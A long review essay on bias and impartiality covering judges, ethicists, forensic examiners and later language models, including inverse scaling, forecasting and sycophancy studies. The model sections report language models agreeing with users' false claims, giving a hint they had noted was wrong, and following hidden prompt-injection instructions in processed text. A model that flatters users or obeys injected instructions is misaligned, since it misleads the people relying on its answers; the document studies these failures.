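This dispute matters more for blaming the judge than for protecting the parties. A judge who checks only the sums that surprise her may be sincere. But if she expects builders to overcharge, she will catch the errors that favour the builder and miss those that favour the homeowner. The builder loses money whether the cause is her expectations or her loyalties. Knowing the cause would still help the court choose a remedy. It could have someone check every sum if the cause is her expectations, or replace her if it is her loyalties.

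### Philosophers and the order of the questions

Numeracy is a general skill, and few of the people in these experiments had studied crime policy. Professional ethicists, by contrast, are experts in the subject they are judging. They know the standard moral dilemmas and the principles at stake, and they are trained largely to look for inconsistencies.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' training protects them from influences that should not affect their judgments. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they compared more than 300 philosophers with larger groups of other academics and non-academics. Everyone judged pairs of imaginary cases, and the researchers varied the order.

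In the best-known pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push someone into its path. Many people accept diverting the trolley and condemn pushing. But people who have just condemned pushing tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who consider the diversion first. The order of the cases changed philosophers' judgments about as much as it changed non-philosophers'.

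After reading the cases, the philosophers said whether they accepted certain general principles. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The order in which the philosophers had read the cases substantially influenced which principles they endorsed. An order effect on judgments of the cases themselves might be partly reasonable, since considering the first case can give people something new to think about when they judge the second. That doesn't excuse the effect on principles, because by then all the philosophers had read the same cases.

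One explanation is that the philosophers chose principles to match the judgments they had just made. Someone who had treated diverting and pushing alike would have less reason to endorse a doctrine that distinguishes them. If this is right, their expertise helped them give a respectable justification for judgments that depended on how the cases happened to be presented. Tetlock's hedgehogs used their theories similarly, to make sense of whatever had happened.

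In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording of a problem adapted from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which a disease threatens 600 people. Some participants read that one programme will save exactly 200 people, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Others read that the first programme will let exactly 400 people die, which is the same outcome. In the original experiment, 72% of people chose the certain outcome when the options were described as lives saved, but only 22% did when they were described as deaths.

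Wording and order swayed the philosophers substantially, and no less than they swayed academics from other fields. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but this did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they already knew the trolley problem were swayed just as easily, as were those who claimed expertise on the issues in question.

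People who believed they had a stable opinion before the experiment were about as sensitive to order and wording as people who did not, so that belief was a poor guide to how steady their judgment was. This finding is the closest either line of research comes to the question of confidence.

These results have limits. A short delay is not the same as years of work on a problem, and participants reported their own expertise. The dilemmas are also famous because people feel pulled both ways, so small influences can change their answers. Philosophers asked whether to torture a child for fun would presumably give the same answer whatever the order of the questions. And because there is no agreed answer to the trolley problem, the experiments measure consistency and cannot show whether philosophers are more often right.

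Later research has found some benefit from expertise. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists and lay people for five well-known biases. The ethicists still showed some of them, but in some cases they did slightly better than the lay people. This is more encouraging than Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results, though most people would expect a career spent studying moral questions to give a larger advantage.

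### Greater skill with the same gap

Neither numeracy nor training in ethics has reliably made people impartial. The claim that skill generally makes people more partial has also lost most of its support. On the best current evidence, numeracy makes people more accurate but leaves their bias about the same.

Suppose a courtroom judge reads 50% of tables correctly when she likes the result and 41% when she doesn't. After a course in statistics, she reads 70% and 61% correctly. Both sides should want her to take the course, because she will make fewer mistakes against each of them. But the side she dislikes is still at a nine-point disadvantage, and her better overall record may make people less likely to look for it.

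More time to think does not seem to remove the gap. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's delay had no effect on the philosophers. Strömbäck and colleagues instead hurried some of their participants, giving them 45 seconds for each table. This cut the typical time from 56 seconds to 32, but the hurried participants were no more or less biased than the others.

Presenting data more clearly improves accuracy, but it may not make people much more impartial. Yu and Opfer drew the same figures as shaded lines of equal length, so that people could compare the proportions by eye. The share who read the data correctly rose from 43% to 56%. The improvement was about the same for the skin cream as for the gun ban, and Yu and Opfer found no sign that the lines reduced political bias in particular.

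Ballarini and Sloman had half of their students choose among competing explanations of the data before answering, including the one that compared proportions correctly. Among the numerate students, accuracy rose from 43% to 68%, and the gap between welcome and unwelcome results fell from 25 points to 3. The small sample weakens this result, as it does their test of Kahan's effect. But the result suggests that numerate people can recognise the right method when they have to compare it with wrong ones, even if they would not have looked for it themselves.

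The gap also shrank among the less numerate students, from 26 points to 11, but this was partly because their accuracy fell from 28% to 13%.

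## Judges and forensic examiners who learn what they should ignore

If better reasoning doesn't stop people from judging welcome and unwelcome results differently, a court can try to keep out the fact that makes a result welcome or unwelcome. Courts routinely exclude some true and relevant information under the rules of evidence. Those rules are based on the view that knowing more doesn't always make a judge fairer.

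### Why courts shut out true information

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005), in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, sort American rules for excluding evidence into two groups. Some protect accuracy by letting a court exclude a true fact that would mislead more than inform. For example, courts usually exclude a witness's criminal conviction more than ten years after the sentence ended, because people who dislike the witness for an old crime may give the conviction too much weight.

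Other rules serve a purpose besides accuracy, and lawmakers may accept less accurate verdicts to achieve it. What a client tells her lawyer may be the best evidence in the case, but if courts could use it, clients would stop telling their lawyers the truth. Courts disregard settlement offers so that people can bargain openly. "Rape-shield" laws keep out a complainant's sexual history, partly because fear of hostile questions about it deters victims from going to court.

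In a jury trial, the judge can look at disputed evidence while the jurors are out of the room, and if she excludes it, they never learn of it. A judge who sits alone has to look at the evidence to exclude it, and must then decide the case as though she hadn't. American courts generally presume that she can. Judges often apply the rules of evidence more loosely when they sit without a jury, on the theory that training and experience keep them from being swayed by what they should ignore. But the appeals judge Learned Hand called the same task, when judges set it for jurors, a "mental gymnastic" beyond their powers or anybody else's.

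### Seven kinds of forbidden fact

Wistrich, a federal magistrate judge, and his two co-authors tested this presumption on 265 sitting judges at five judicial conferences. The judges decided invented cases as if there were no jury. In each case, some judges read a fact that they had to disregard. These judges usually ruled first on whether to admit it, and the researchers compared those who had excluded it with those who had never seen it.

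| Fact that some judges learned | Outcome | Judges who didn't know it | Judges who knew it but had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff had offered to settle for $175,000 | Average award | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff had offered to settle for $10 million | Average award | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Found for plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Complainant's sexual history | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
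| Plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| What an offender told prosecutors under a promise | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| What a police search had turned up | Thought the search justified | 24% | 28% |
| Confession taken after police refused a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The first two rows come from a case about a schoolteacher who lost his right arm when a delivery company's truck hit him. The company admitted fault, so the judge only had to set the damages. She had earlier presided over failed settlement talks, in which the teacher's lawyer had named a sum. The materials reminded judges that they couldn't use the talks as evidence, but a low demand more than halved the average award and a high one nearly tripled it. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means starting from an available number and adjusting too little. A few very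 large awards distort the averages, and the medians moved less. The low demand lowered the median from $600,000 to $500,000, and the high one raised it from $700,000 to $1 million.

In the second case, a consultant called Jones claimed that, over breakfast, a film studio's owner had promised him a producer's credit. The owner was now in a coma, and a waitress thought she had overheard them discussing it. Some judges also read a transcript in which Jones told his lawyer that he had been too nervous to ask for the credit. Of the 24 judges who ruled this conversation privileged, seven found for Jones, compared with 25 of the 45 who did not know about it. One judge added a "recuse self" option to the questionnaire and chose it.

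The sexual assault case concerned two students at a party. The complainant had bruises and had gone to the police within two hours. Some judges read testimony that she often got drunk and had rough sex with men she had just met. Thirty-five of them excluded it, but only seven of those convicted, compared with 27 of the 55 judges who hadn't seen it. Of the 13 who admitted it, one convicted. The samples are too small to show whether excluding the testimony affected the verdict.

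In the case of a mechanic whose arm had been crippled by a faulty machine, his old fraud convictions lowered the average award by 12%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect on the drug offender was clearer, though fewer than 30 judges decided his case. Of the 13 who knew nothing damaging, 12 gave him the 78-month minimum, and the researchers excluded the other, who went below it. The remaining judges read that he had helped to make methamphetamine in a basement where a 15-year-old girl tried out the batches. He had told prosecutors this after they promised not to use it against him. Thirteen of these judges refused to count it, but seven of the 13 still sentenced him to more than the minimum.

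In one case, knowing what a search had found had no clear effect on judges' decisions. A police officer smelled what he took to be burnt methamphetamine near a parked car. Some judges decided whether to let him search the boot. Others learned that he had already searched it and found ten pounds of the drug and a gun used in a murder that evening. About the same share of each group thought he had good enough grounds for the search.

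In the other experiment, police questioned a robbery suspect for two hours after he had twice asked for a lawyer. He then wrote a confession containing a detail they hadn't told him. All but one of the 54 judges who read the confession excluded it, and they convicted about as often as judges who never saw it. These experiments could have missed modest effects. If knowing the search result had changed the ruling by ten percentage points, the researchers would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

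### More accurate, but less fair under the rules

Not all of the forbidden facts made the judges less accurate. The cases are invented, so nobody can check the verdicts, but Jones's words suggest that he was never promised a credit. The judges who let those words influence them probably came closer to the truth, but they also took away a protection the law had given him. In the robbery case, most judges followed the rule and acquitted a man who was very likely guilty. The settlement demand, however, changed the awards a lot even though the judges could learn little about the arm from it, because it reflected a lawyer's bargaining as much as his client's injury.

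Confidence came up only once, in an earlier version of the sexual assault case. The evidence in that version was so weak that almost nobody convicted, whether or not they knew the complainant's history, but judges who had read about it were more confident in their acquittals. Like the clinicians who read more of Joseph Kidd's file, they gained confidence from extra information that hardly changed their answers.

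Judges also seem to underestimate how much such information affects them. *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski, 2017) describes an experiment in which administrative law judges set damages for the distress of a sacked secretary. She testified that she had seen a similar case on television. When she also mentioned the amount awarded in that case, $415,300, the median award rose from $6,250 to $50,000. A separate group of appellate judges all said the testimony was inadmissible, but 87% thought that admitting it would have been a harmless error, so most of them would presumably have let the larger awards stand on appeal.

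### Why the confession had so little effect

Psychologists offer several reasons why people fail to ignore what they know. People may not want to ignore a fact, especially if it seems important and nobody explains why they shouldn't use it. Trying not to think about something can also keep it in mind. Students told not to think of a white bear thought of one more than once a minute. A fact can also change how a person interprets the other evidence. A judge who has read Jones's admission may find the waitress less reliable and never notice why.

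A more cynical explanation is that the judges could have ignored the facts but chose not to, because they preferred what they saw as a just result. Wistrich and colleagues accept that this is possible in the sexual assault case. They find it hard to believe in the case of the settlement talks, since there is no obvious reason of justice to award a man less for his arm because his lawyer had asked for less.

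None of this explains why the search and the confession made no difference to the judges' decisions. Both cases involve constitutional rights, but the researchers doubted that judges care less about attorney-client privilege than about those rights. They tentatively suggested that judges are more careful when a higher court is likely to review their decisions. Appeal courts often review convictions and rulings on searches, but they rarely change an award of damages and can't normally overturn an acquittal.

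Wistrich and Rachlinski report that, in later research, judges did pay attention to confessions after all, but offset their influence to penalise the police for breaking the rules. If so, the confession pushed the judges in the robbery case towards convicting, and their disapproval of the police roughly cancelled this out. They would pass a swap test on this case, but they might fail one in which the crime was worse or the police had behaved a little better.

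The finding about searches held up in a series of studies. Wistrich and Rachlinski think this is because the law on searches is intricate, so judges have to work through the precedents instead of trusting their first impression. General experience doesn't seem to be enough. Wistrich and colleagues found no clear sign, in any scenario where they checked, that judges with more years on the bench were better at ignoring the fact they were supposed to disregard.

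They therefore recommended keeping such facts away from whoever decides the case. One judge could handle the settlement talks and another the trial, although the second would have to learn the case from the beginning. They also saw their results as a reason to prefer juries, since a judge can keep information from jurors but not from herself.

### Fingerprint examiners who heard the background story

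Forensic science has a similar problem. An examiner comparing a crime-scene mark with a suspect's fingerprint doesn't need to know whether the suspect has confessed, but police often tell her.

In a study published in 2006, the psychologist Itiel Dror and two colleagues tested five experienced fingerprint examiners. About five years earlier, each had declared a pair of prints a match in ordinary casework. Each examiner now saw the same pair again, but was falsely told that it was the pair that had led the FBI to link an innocent American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The researchers asked the examiners to ignore this story and judge only the prints. One still called them a match, three said they didn't match, and the fifth couldn't decide.

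Dror and David Charlton then gave six examiners eight pairs each from their own past cases. Half of the pairs came with a story, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody at the time of the crime. Four of the six examiners contradicted themselves at least once. They changed their answers on about one in six of the pairs that came with a story, but also on some that came without one, so context doesn't explain all of the inconsistency.

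Eleven examiners are too few to show how common the problem is in real laboratories, and the Madrid story was unusually strong because it led examiners to believe that other experts had already got the same prints wrong. The studies are striking because eight of the eleven changed at least one of their own earlier verdicts on the same prints, which a difference in skill between examiners can't explain.

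Dror and others have since proposed a fixed order of work, which they call linear sequential unmasking. The examiner first studies the mark from the crime scene alone and writes down its features. She then sees the suspect's print and, last, any background she needs. If she changes her mind, she records what she changed and when. She doesn't have to forget anything, and a court can see which conclusions she reached before she learned the background.

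A surveyor in the roof dispute could do the same by inspecting the tiles before reading the homeowner's angry letters. This is harder for a judge, who must eventually weigh all the admissible evidence together, but she could still write down a provisional award before learning what the parties had offered to accept.

### Judges whose politics didn't affect their reading of a statute

Judges should also leave politics out of a case, and they did much better at this. Dan Kahan, who led the original experiment with the gun table, later tested the legal profession in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016). The participants were 253 American state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They answered short questions about equality and the role of government, which measured their outlook as a proxy for their politics. They then decided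 two invented cases that depended on an unclear phrase in a statute.

The first statute banned "depositing" junk or debris in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in protected desert on the Mexican border, planning to refill them. They were aid workers helping migrants who crossed illegally in one version of the case, and builders working on a fence to keep migrants out in the other. This difference was irrelevant under the statute, so the experiment was a swap test.

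The second case concerned a police officer who leaked confidential information about a private citizen. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly" broke the ban on such leaks, and the officer said he hadn't known the ban existed. Participants had to decide whether not knowing about the ban was a defence. In one version, he had warned a family planning centre that offered abortion services about a job applicant who secretly belonged to an anti-abortion group. In the other, he had warned an anti-abortion centre about an undercover supporter of abortion rights.

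Members of the public often read the same words differently depending on who the defendants were. Among those who favoured hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% found that the aid workers had broken the littering law, but only 41% said this of the builders. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, 52% found a violation by the aid workers and 74% by the builders. The table below combines the two cases and shows an estimate of how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their outlook.

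| Group | Shift towards the welcome verdict | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 points | ± 6 |
| Law students | 12 points | ± 14 |
| Lawyers | 2 points | ± 14 |
| Judges | −5 points | ± 12 |

The judges showed no sign of favouring the side they might have been expected to like. Kahan and colleagues calculated that these results were 20 times more likely if judges had no bias than if they had a ten-point bias, but less than three times more likely than if they had a five-point bias, so a small bias is still possible. The students' result is less certain than the researchers' summary suggests. It fits best with a bias about half as large as the public's, but it could also be due to chance.

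These judges, like the lawyers and students, divided along the same political lines as the public when they rated the dangers of climate change, legal marijuana and other disputed matters. Whatever protected their decisions in the two cases from political bias didn't extend to their other opinions.

Kahan and colleagues explain this with legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's idea that training gives lawyers a "situation sense". A lawyer sees at once which features of a case matter, much as an experienced chess player sees which positions are promising. Someone without the training is more likely to notice that the defendants were helping migrants. Since the lawyers did about as well as the judges, the researchers credit legal training and practice rather than the habit of being neutral on the bench.

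Lawyers chose to go to law school, so they may have differed from the public before they started. That wouldn't easily explain why they were impartial about statutes but divided about climate change. Familiarity might explain it, because the judges had probably held their views on climate change for years but had never seen the littering case before. Researchers could separate the effects of training and familiarity by giving judges a new problem with no law in it, such as the table about gun bans.

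### Easy cases and judges who knew they were in a study

One criticism is that the problems were too simple, because politics can have little effect when nearly every trained reader sees the same answer. That may be true of the leak problem, where more than 80% of lawyers found a violation, whatever their outlook and whichever centre benefited. It is less true of the water container problem, where between a quarter and two-fifths of lawyers found a violation, so they disagreed enough for an effect of politics to appear.

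Real disputes can also depend on values in a way that these two didn't. An earlier study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci gave judges and students research on whether the death penalty deters crime. Politics affected whether the students would admit the research as evidence, but not whether the judges would. But when both groups decided how much the research should count in ruling on whether the death penalty was constitutional, their answers followed their opinions. Kahan and colleagues reply that moral values are a legitimate part of that legal question. They may be right, but the outcome for a prisoner could still depend on which judge heard the case.

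The judges also knew they were in a study of legal reasoning. Each saw only one version of each case, but an experienced judge who reads about migrants or abortion may well suspect a test of bias. Knowing about a study doesn't always help, since the judges in the experiments on forbidden facts also knew and were still influenced. But people accuse judges of political bias far more often than of being swayed by a number, so judges may guard against political bias more.

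Research on race suggests that judges guard against a bias when they can tell it might affect them. Wistrich and Rachlinski report that White judges convicted about 80% of defendants in an invented assault case, whether the materials described the defendant as Black or White. In a second experiment, the researchers never mentioned race. Instead, they flashed words associated with Black Americans on a screen, too briefly to read, before the judges dealt with two juvenile offenders. Judges who more easily linked White faces with good words in a sorting test then became harsher, while those with the opposite tendency became more lenient. These differences were small, but Kahan's judges may have been impartial partly because the political content was so obvious.

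Legal training and experience may protect judges from irrelevant influences in only part of their work. In one experiment, more than 100 Minnesota judges set punitive damages against a business that had dumped chemicals in a lake and injured a swimmer. The median was $1 million when the owner came from Minnesota and $1.75 million when he came from Wisconsin. Setting damages is as much a judge's job as reading a statute, but no text or precedent fixes the amount. In the search cases, by contrast, detailed precedent seems to have helped judges. However, sympathy for a defendant affected how judges read a medical marijuana statute in another experiment, although Kahan and colleagues argue that the facts behind the sympathy were legally relevant.

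If clear rules provide most of the protection, the judge in the roof dispute might read the contract the same way for a local builder and an outsider, but then order the outsider to pay more.

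## Tasks on which larger or longer-thinking language models do worse

Training a larger language model on more text, or letting a model reason for longer before it answers, usually makes the answers more accurate. Since 2021, however, researchers have collected examples of inverse scaling, where the answers get worse instead.

### Popular falsehoods and the Inverse Scaling Prize

One of the best-known early cases is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a set of 817 questions that some people would get wrong because of a superstition or misconception. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Within each family of models, the largest were generally the least truthful. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer about what mirrors are, while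 the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

A model trained to predict text learns what people tend to write, including their superstitions, and a larger model learns this better. Larger models did better than smaller ones on questions with the same grammatical form but no popular misconception behind them.

The test's design put large models at a slight disadvantage. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful, which favoured models that said little. They also removed many questions that the largest GPT-3 reliably got right. But the trend also appeared in other model families, and in a multiple-choice version where models could not give vague answers.

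*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find more such tasks, the Inverse Scaling Prize. The organisers gave 11 of the 99 entries a third prize. They awarded no first or second prize, partly because many entries didn't show convincingly that the failure would matter in real use. They proposed four causes, shown here with an example of each.

| Proposed cause | Example | Typical mistake of larger models |
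|---|---|---|
| Memorised text overrides the instructions | Finish "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy" | "Fonder" |
| Imitation of human errors | If John has a pet, he has a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | "No" |
| An easier task resembles the real one | Is a beagle *not* a type of dog, or *not* a type of pigeon? | "Dog" |
| Solved examples suggest a wrong rule | Was a bet a good decision? | Judging the bet by its result |

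The last task is hindsight neglect. The model first reads ten solved examples in which every good bet won money and every bad bet lost it. It then reads that David took a bet with a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. On average, this bet loses 0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5 = $46.70, but David won. The right answer is that he made a bad decision.

Small models did about as well as guessing on the yes-or-no questions, while many larger ones did worse. A model has to apply some rule consistently to score below chance, and the larger models had apparently learned to treat a decision as good if it turned out well. A judge who reasoned this way would find a builder careless merely because the roof leaked.

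McKenzie and colleagues also describe early tests of impartiality in which larger models showed more bias about gender, religion, race and nationality when the text didn't give enough information to determine the right answer. They suggest the models were imitating patterns in human writing.

### Declines that reversed

Many of these trends reversed when researchers tried larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested PaLM, a family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters, on the 11 winning tasks. Google had trained the largest with about five times as much computing power as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, improved throughout on one, and kept falling on four.

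Jason Wei and colleagues hypothesize that a medium-sized model does an easier task instead of the real one, while a large enough model can ignore the easier task and do the real one. A medium-sized model might know that beagles are dogs, for example, but miss the word "not". On several tasks, however, the largest PaLM was still no better than the smallest. Adding a single solved example to the prompt did stop the overall decline on the four remaining tasks.

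Accuracy on hindsight neglect fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then rose sharply to 100% with GPT-4. GPT-4 still did badly on the altered quotations. For *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues ran the Prize tasks on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. These models got hindsight neglect almost entirely right, and longer reasoning generally caused little decline on the Prize tasks.

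The contest's organisers thought one weakness, prompt injection, was likely to last. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in text that the model is only supposed to process. As models in the contest got larger, they first got better at resisting these instructions and then got worse, probably because a model that is better at following instructions also follows the hidden ones. A party to a lawsuit could try this by putting an instruction to the judge in a letter submitted as evidence.

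### Models that agree with the person asking

A model may answer a neutral question correctly but change its answer to agree with a user who has stated an opinion. Researchers call this sycophancy. It is a failure of impartiality, and a swap test can measure it by changing only the user's stated opinion.

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found that sycophancy increased with size in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters, and that training on human feedback did not reduce it. Jerry Wei's team at Google DeepMind found the same trend in PaLM (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*). On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, sycophancy rose by about 20% between the models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, and by another 10% at 540 billion. Wei's team suggests that larger models may be better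 at working out which answer matches the user's opinion.

Language models can agree with a user's false claim that they would otherwise reject. All but the smallest of the instruction-tuned PaLM models tested rejected absurd sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446, almost every time. But when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who agreed with the sum, the models tended to agree as well.

Jerry Wei and colleagues then trained the models on examples in which the user's opinion had nothing to do with whether a claim was true. After this training, the larger models rejected nearly all the false sums whatever the user thought, but the smallest model agreed with all of them. It may have known too little to tell which claims in the training examples were true. The larger models' knowledge had not been enough to make them impartial before the training, but the training's success seems to have depended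 on it.

Later studies differ on how model size affects sycophancy. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) reports that larger models were no less sycophantic in the Llama-2 family and more sycophantic in the Qwen family. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports that sycophancy fell steeply with size among small open models that score pictures of fantasy characters.

In *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026), stronger models were more likely to accept a wrong hint on hard mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 never accepted one on the hard problems, but it did on 24–32% of easier ones. The paper suggests that to accept a wrong hint, a model needs some ability to build a plausible argument for it. In the eight failures the paper examines closely, the stronger model worked out the right answer, noted that the hint was wrong and then gave the hint as its answer. This resembles motivated reasoning in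 people, but eight failures are too few to show how common it is.

The largest recent comparison suggests that newer models resist some ways of asking for agreement but not others. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. Neither option was correct, so any effect of the user's preference was a failure of impartiality. When the user wrote "Luna is the better choice, right?", newer models often agreed less than they did with a neutral question, while some older ones agreed more.

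When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" and then asked the neutral question, 105 of the 106 models agreed more, by 24 percentage points on average. Sounding unsure also helped the user get agreement. Compared with the neutral case, Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less when the sentence ended in "right?" but 14 points more when it ended in "maybe?". Parikh could not separate the effects of capability and release date, since newer models are usually more capable and many companies don't publish their models' sizes.

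In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 102 models and found no sign that sycophancy was increasing over time. Their main experiment, on 1,500 people, also suggests that a sycophantic adviser can be useful. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's first inclination than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after talking to it than people who had no chatbot. They also did somewhat better on problems with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann think people learned from the information in the advice and allowed for its slant.

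A slant towards whoever is asking matters more in a judge, who has two parties to satisfy. *PARROT* (2025) describes a study in which 11 models affirmed users far more than people did and often endorsed incompatible moral claims. If the homeowner and the builder each asked such a model about the leaking roof, it might tell both that they were in the right.

Some of this behaviour comes from post-training rather than size. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 model versions from different stages of training. Every model was already inclined to defer to a claim in the prompt before post-training. The tendency to abandon an answer when the user objected was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every post-trained model. A developer who wants a model to stand by a correct verdict may therefore achieve more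 by changing its post-training than by changing its size.

### More time to reason

Gema and colleagues designed tasks to test whether longer reasoning could make models do worse. In the simplest task, the model reads that it has an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits it has. Between the description and the question, the researchers inserted up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, or pieces of code.

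Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy on questions containing the probability statements fell to about 85–90% as it reasoned longer. On questions with five of these statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied much less.

The evidence that longer reasoning caused the errors is stronger for Claude than for R1. In one version of the experiment, the researchers told each model how much to reason. In the other, they let it choose, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Claude's accuracy fell in both versions, but R1's steep decline appeared only in the second. R1 may therefore have reasoned longer when it was already going wrong.

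The distractions lowered accuracy only when they looked useful. Accuracy stayed almost perfect when the researchers inserted philosophical remarks or facts about human biases instead. The models seem to have tried to use every number and line of code they were given, much as a conscientious judge might look for the relevance of every document in a file.

General knowledge could also mislead the models. The researchers wrote questions that resembled famous puzzles but had trivial answers. One began like the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Models often identified the famous puzzle and applied its complicated solution. Adding irrelevant statements sometimes improved their accuracy, apparently by making the puzzle harder to recognise.

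In a more realistic task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, but some models gave more weight to sleep and stress as they reasoned longer. Something similar happened to the people who thought about the details of a sports match before predicting the winner. Showing the models eight or 16 other students with their actual grades mostly corrected the problem, though not for o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

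### How often the smaller model wins

These tasks can't show how common inverse scaling is, because researchers designed or selected them to find it. Standard tests give a better idea. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models, with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters, on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Large models did better on 48% of the problems and small models on 8% (115 problems). On the rest, neither group was clearly better.

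Hakim attributes much of the large models' trouble with the 115 problems to wordiness. When prompted for a short answer, the large models gained 26 percentage points of accuracy on these problems, while the small models lost three. The small models' lead shrank from 44 points to 15, and the large models overtook them on the mathematics and science problems.

This probably overstates the benefit of brevity. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, so almost any change of prompt might have raised the models' scores. A fairer test would also ask for short answers to problems that large models usually get right. Asking for short answers also did not narrow the gap on questions about a written passage, where Hakim thinks models need some elaboration to combine information from several sentences. Most legal disputes resemble those questions more than arithmetic problems.

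*On the Limits of Scale*, an October 2026 study by Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, found a similar pattern in models that interpret both pictures and text. It compared larger and smaller models from the same family on different categories of question. The larger model did better in 75% of the 10,434 comparisons, while the smaller one won by at least five questions in 375 (3.6%). When only the smallest and largest models in each family were compared, the smaller one won by that margin in just nine of 666 cases.

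Some of the 375 cases in which a smaller model beat a larger one are probably due to chance, since the researchers made thousands of comparisons and some categories had only 20 questions. Other gaps are too large to dismiss easily. In the Molmo 2 family, the smaller model solved 79% of a set of jigsaw problems and the larger one 59%. Asking the models to reason step by step removed or reversed most of the smaller models' leads, but 96 remained. Part of the change came from the smaller models doing worse.

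On standard tests, a larger model is usually better, and a much larger one nearly always is. The exceptions also differ in how easily developers or users can correct them. Distraction caused the errors on the fruit questions and probably many of those on the beagle questions. A larger model, a solved example or a clearer prompt often helps with such errors.

In other cases, the model had learned something that did not suit the question, such as a superstition, a famous quotation or the solution to a well-known puzzle. Training on more text of the same kind can make the model more likely to repeat it. Lin and colleagues therefore recommended training models to be truthful rather than relying on size alone.

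Both kinds of comparison can miss sycophancy, because standard test questions don't usually include what the asker hopes to hear. A court that chose its model by accuracy on such tests could get one that reads the building contract correctly but still favours whichever party typed the question.

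## Language models forecasting epidemics, house prices and inflation

Most standard tests check only whether a model picks the right answer, but some judgments require an estimate of a quantity, with a range that reflects how uncertain the estimate is. For example, a court that compensates a shopkeeper for years of lost profits has to estimate those profits, and an estimate that is far too high can do a lot of harm.

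In May 2026, Nick Merrill, Jaeho Lee and Ezra Karger reported inverse scaling in such forecasts. They tested 29 language models from seven companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. More capable models gave better short-range forecasts but worse long-range ones. On many tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, performance had improved again in the largest models, but in this study the most capable models did among the worst.

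### Scoring a range of outcomes

For each quantity, the models estimated the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. If a forecaster is well calibrated, the outcome falls below her 90th percentile nine times out of ten.

Pinball loss scores one of these figures at a time. For a 90th-percentile forecast f and an outcome y, the loss is

0.9 × (y − f) if the outcome is above the forecast, and
0.1 × (f − y) if it is below.

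Suppose two models forecast the number of measles cases in a state. Their losses depend heavily on what happens next:

| 90th-percentile forecast | Loss if there are 500 cases | Loss if there are 9,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 150 | 6,300 |
| 10,000 | 950 | 100 |

The uneven weights give forecasters a reason to report their honest estimate. Raising the forecast by one case adds 0.1 to the loss if the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts 0.9 if the outcome is above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected loss until the chance of a higher outcome falls to 10%. If 500 and 9,000 cases were the only possible outcomes, the forecast of 10,000 would have the lower average loss whenever the chance of 9,000 was above about 11%, so one season with 500 cases doesn't show that 10,000 was a bad forecast.

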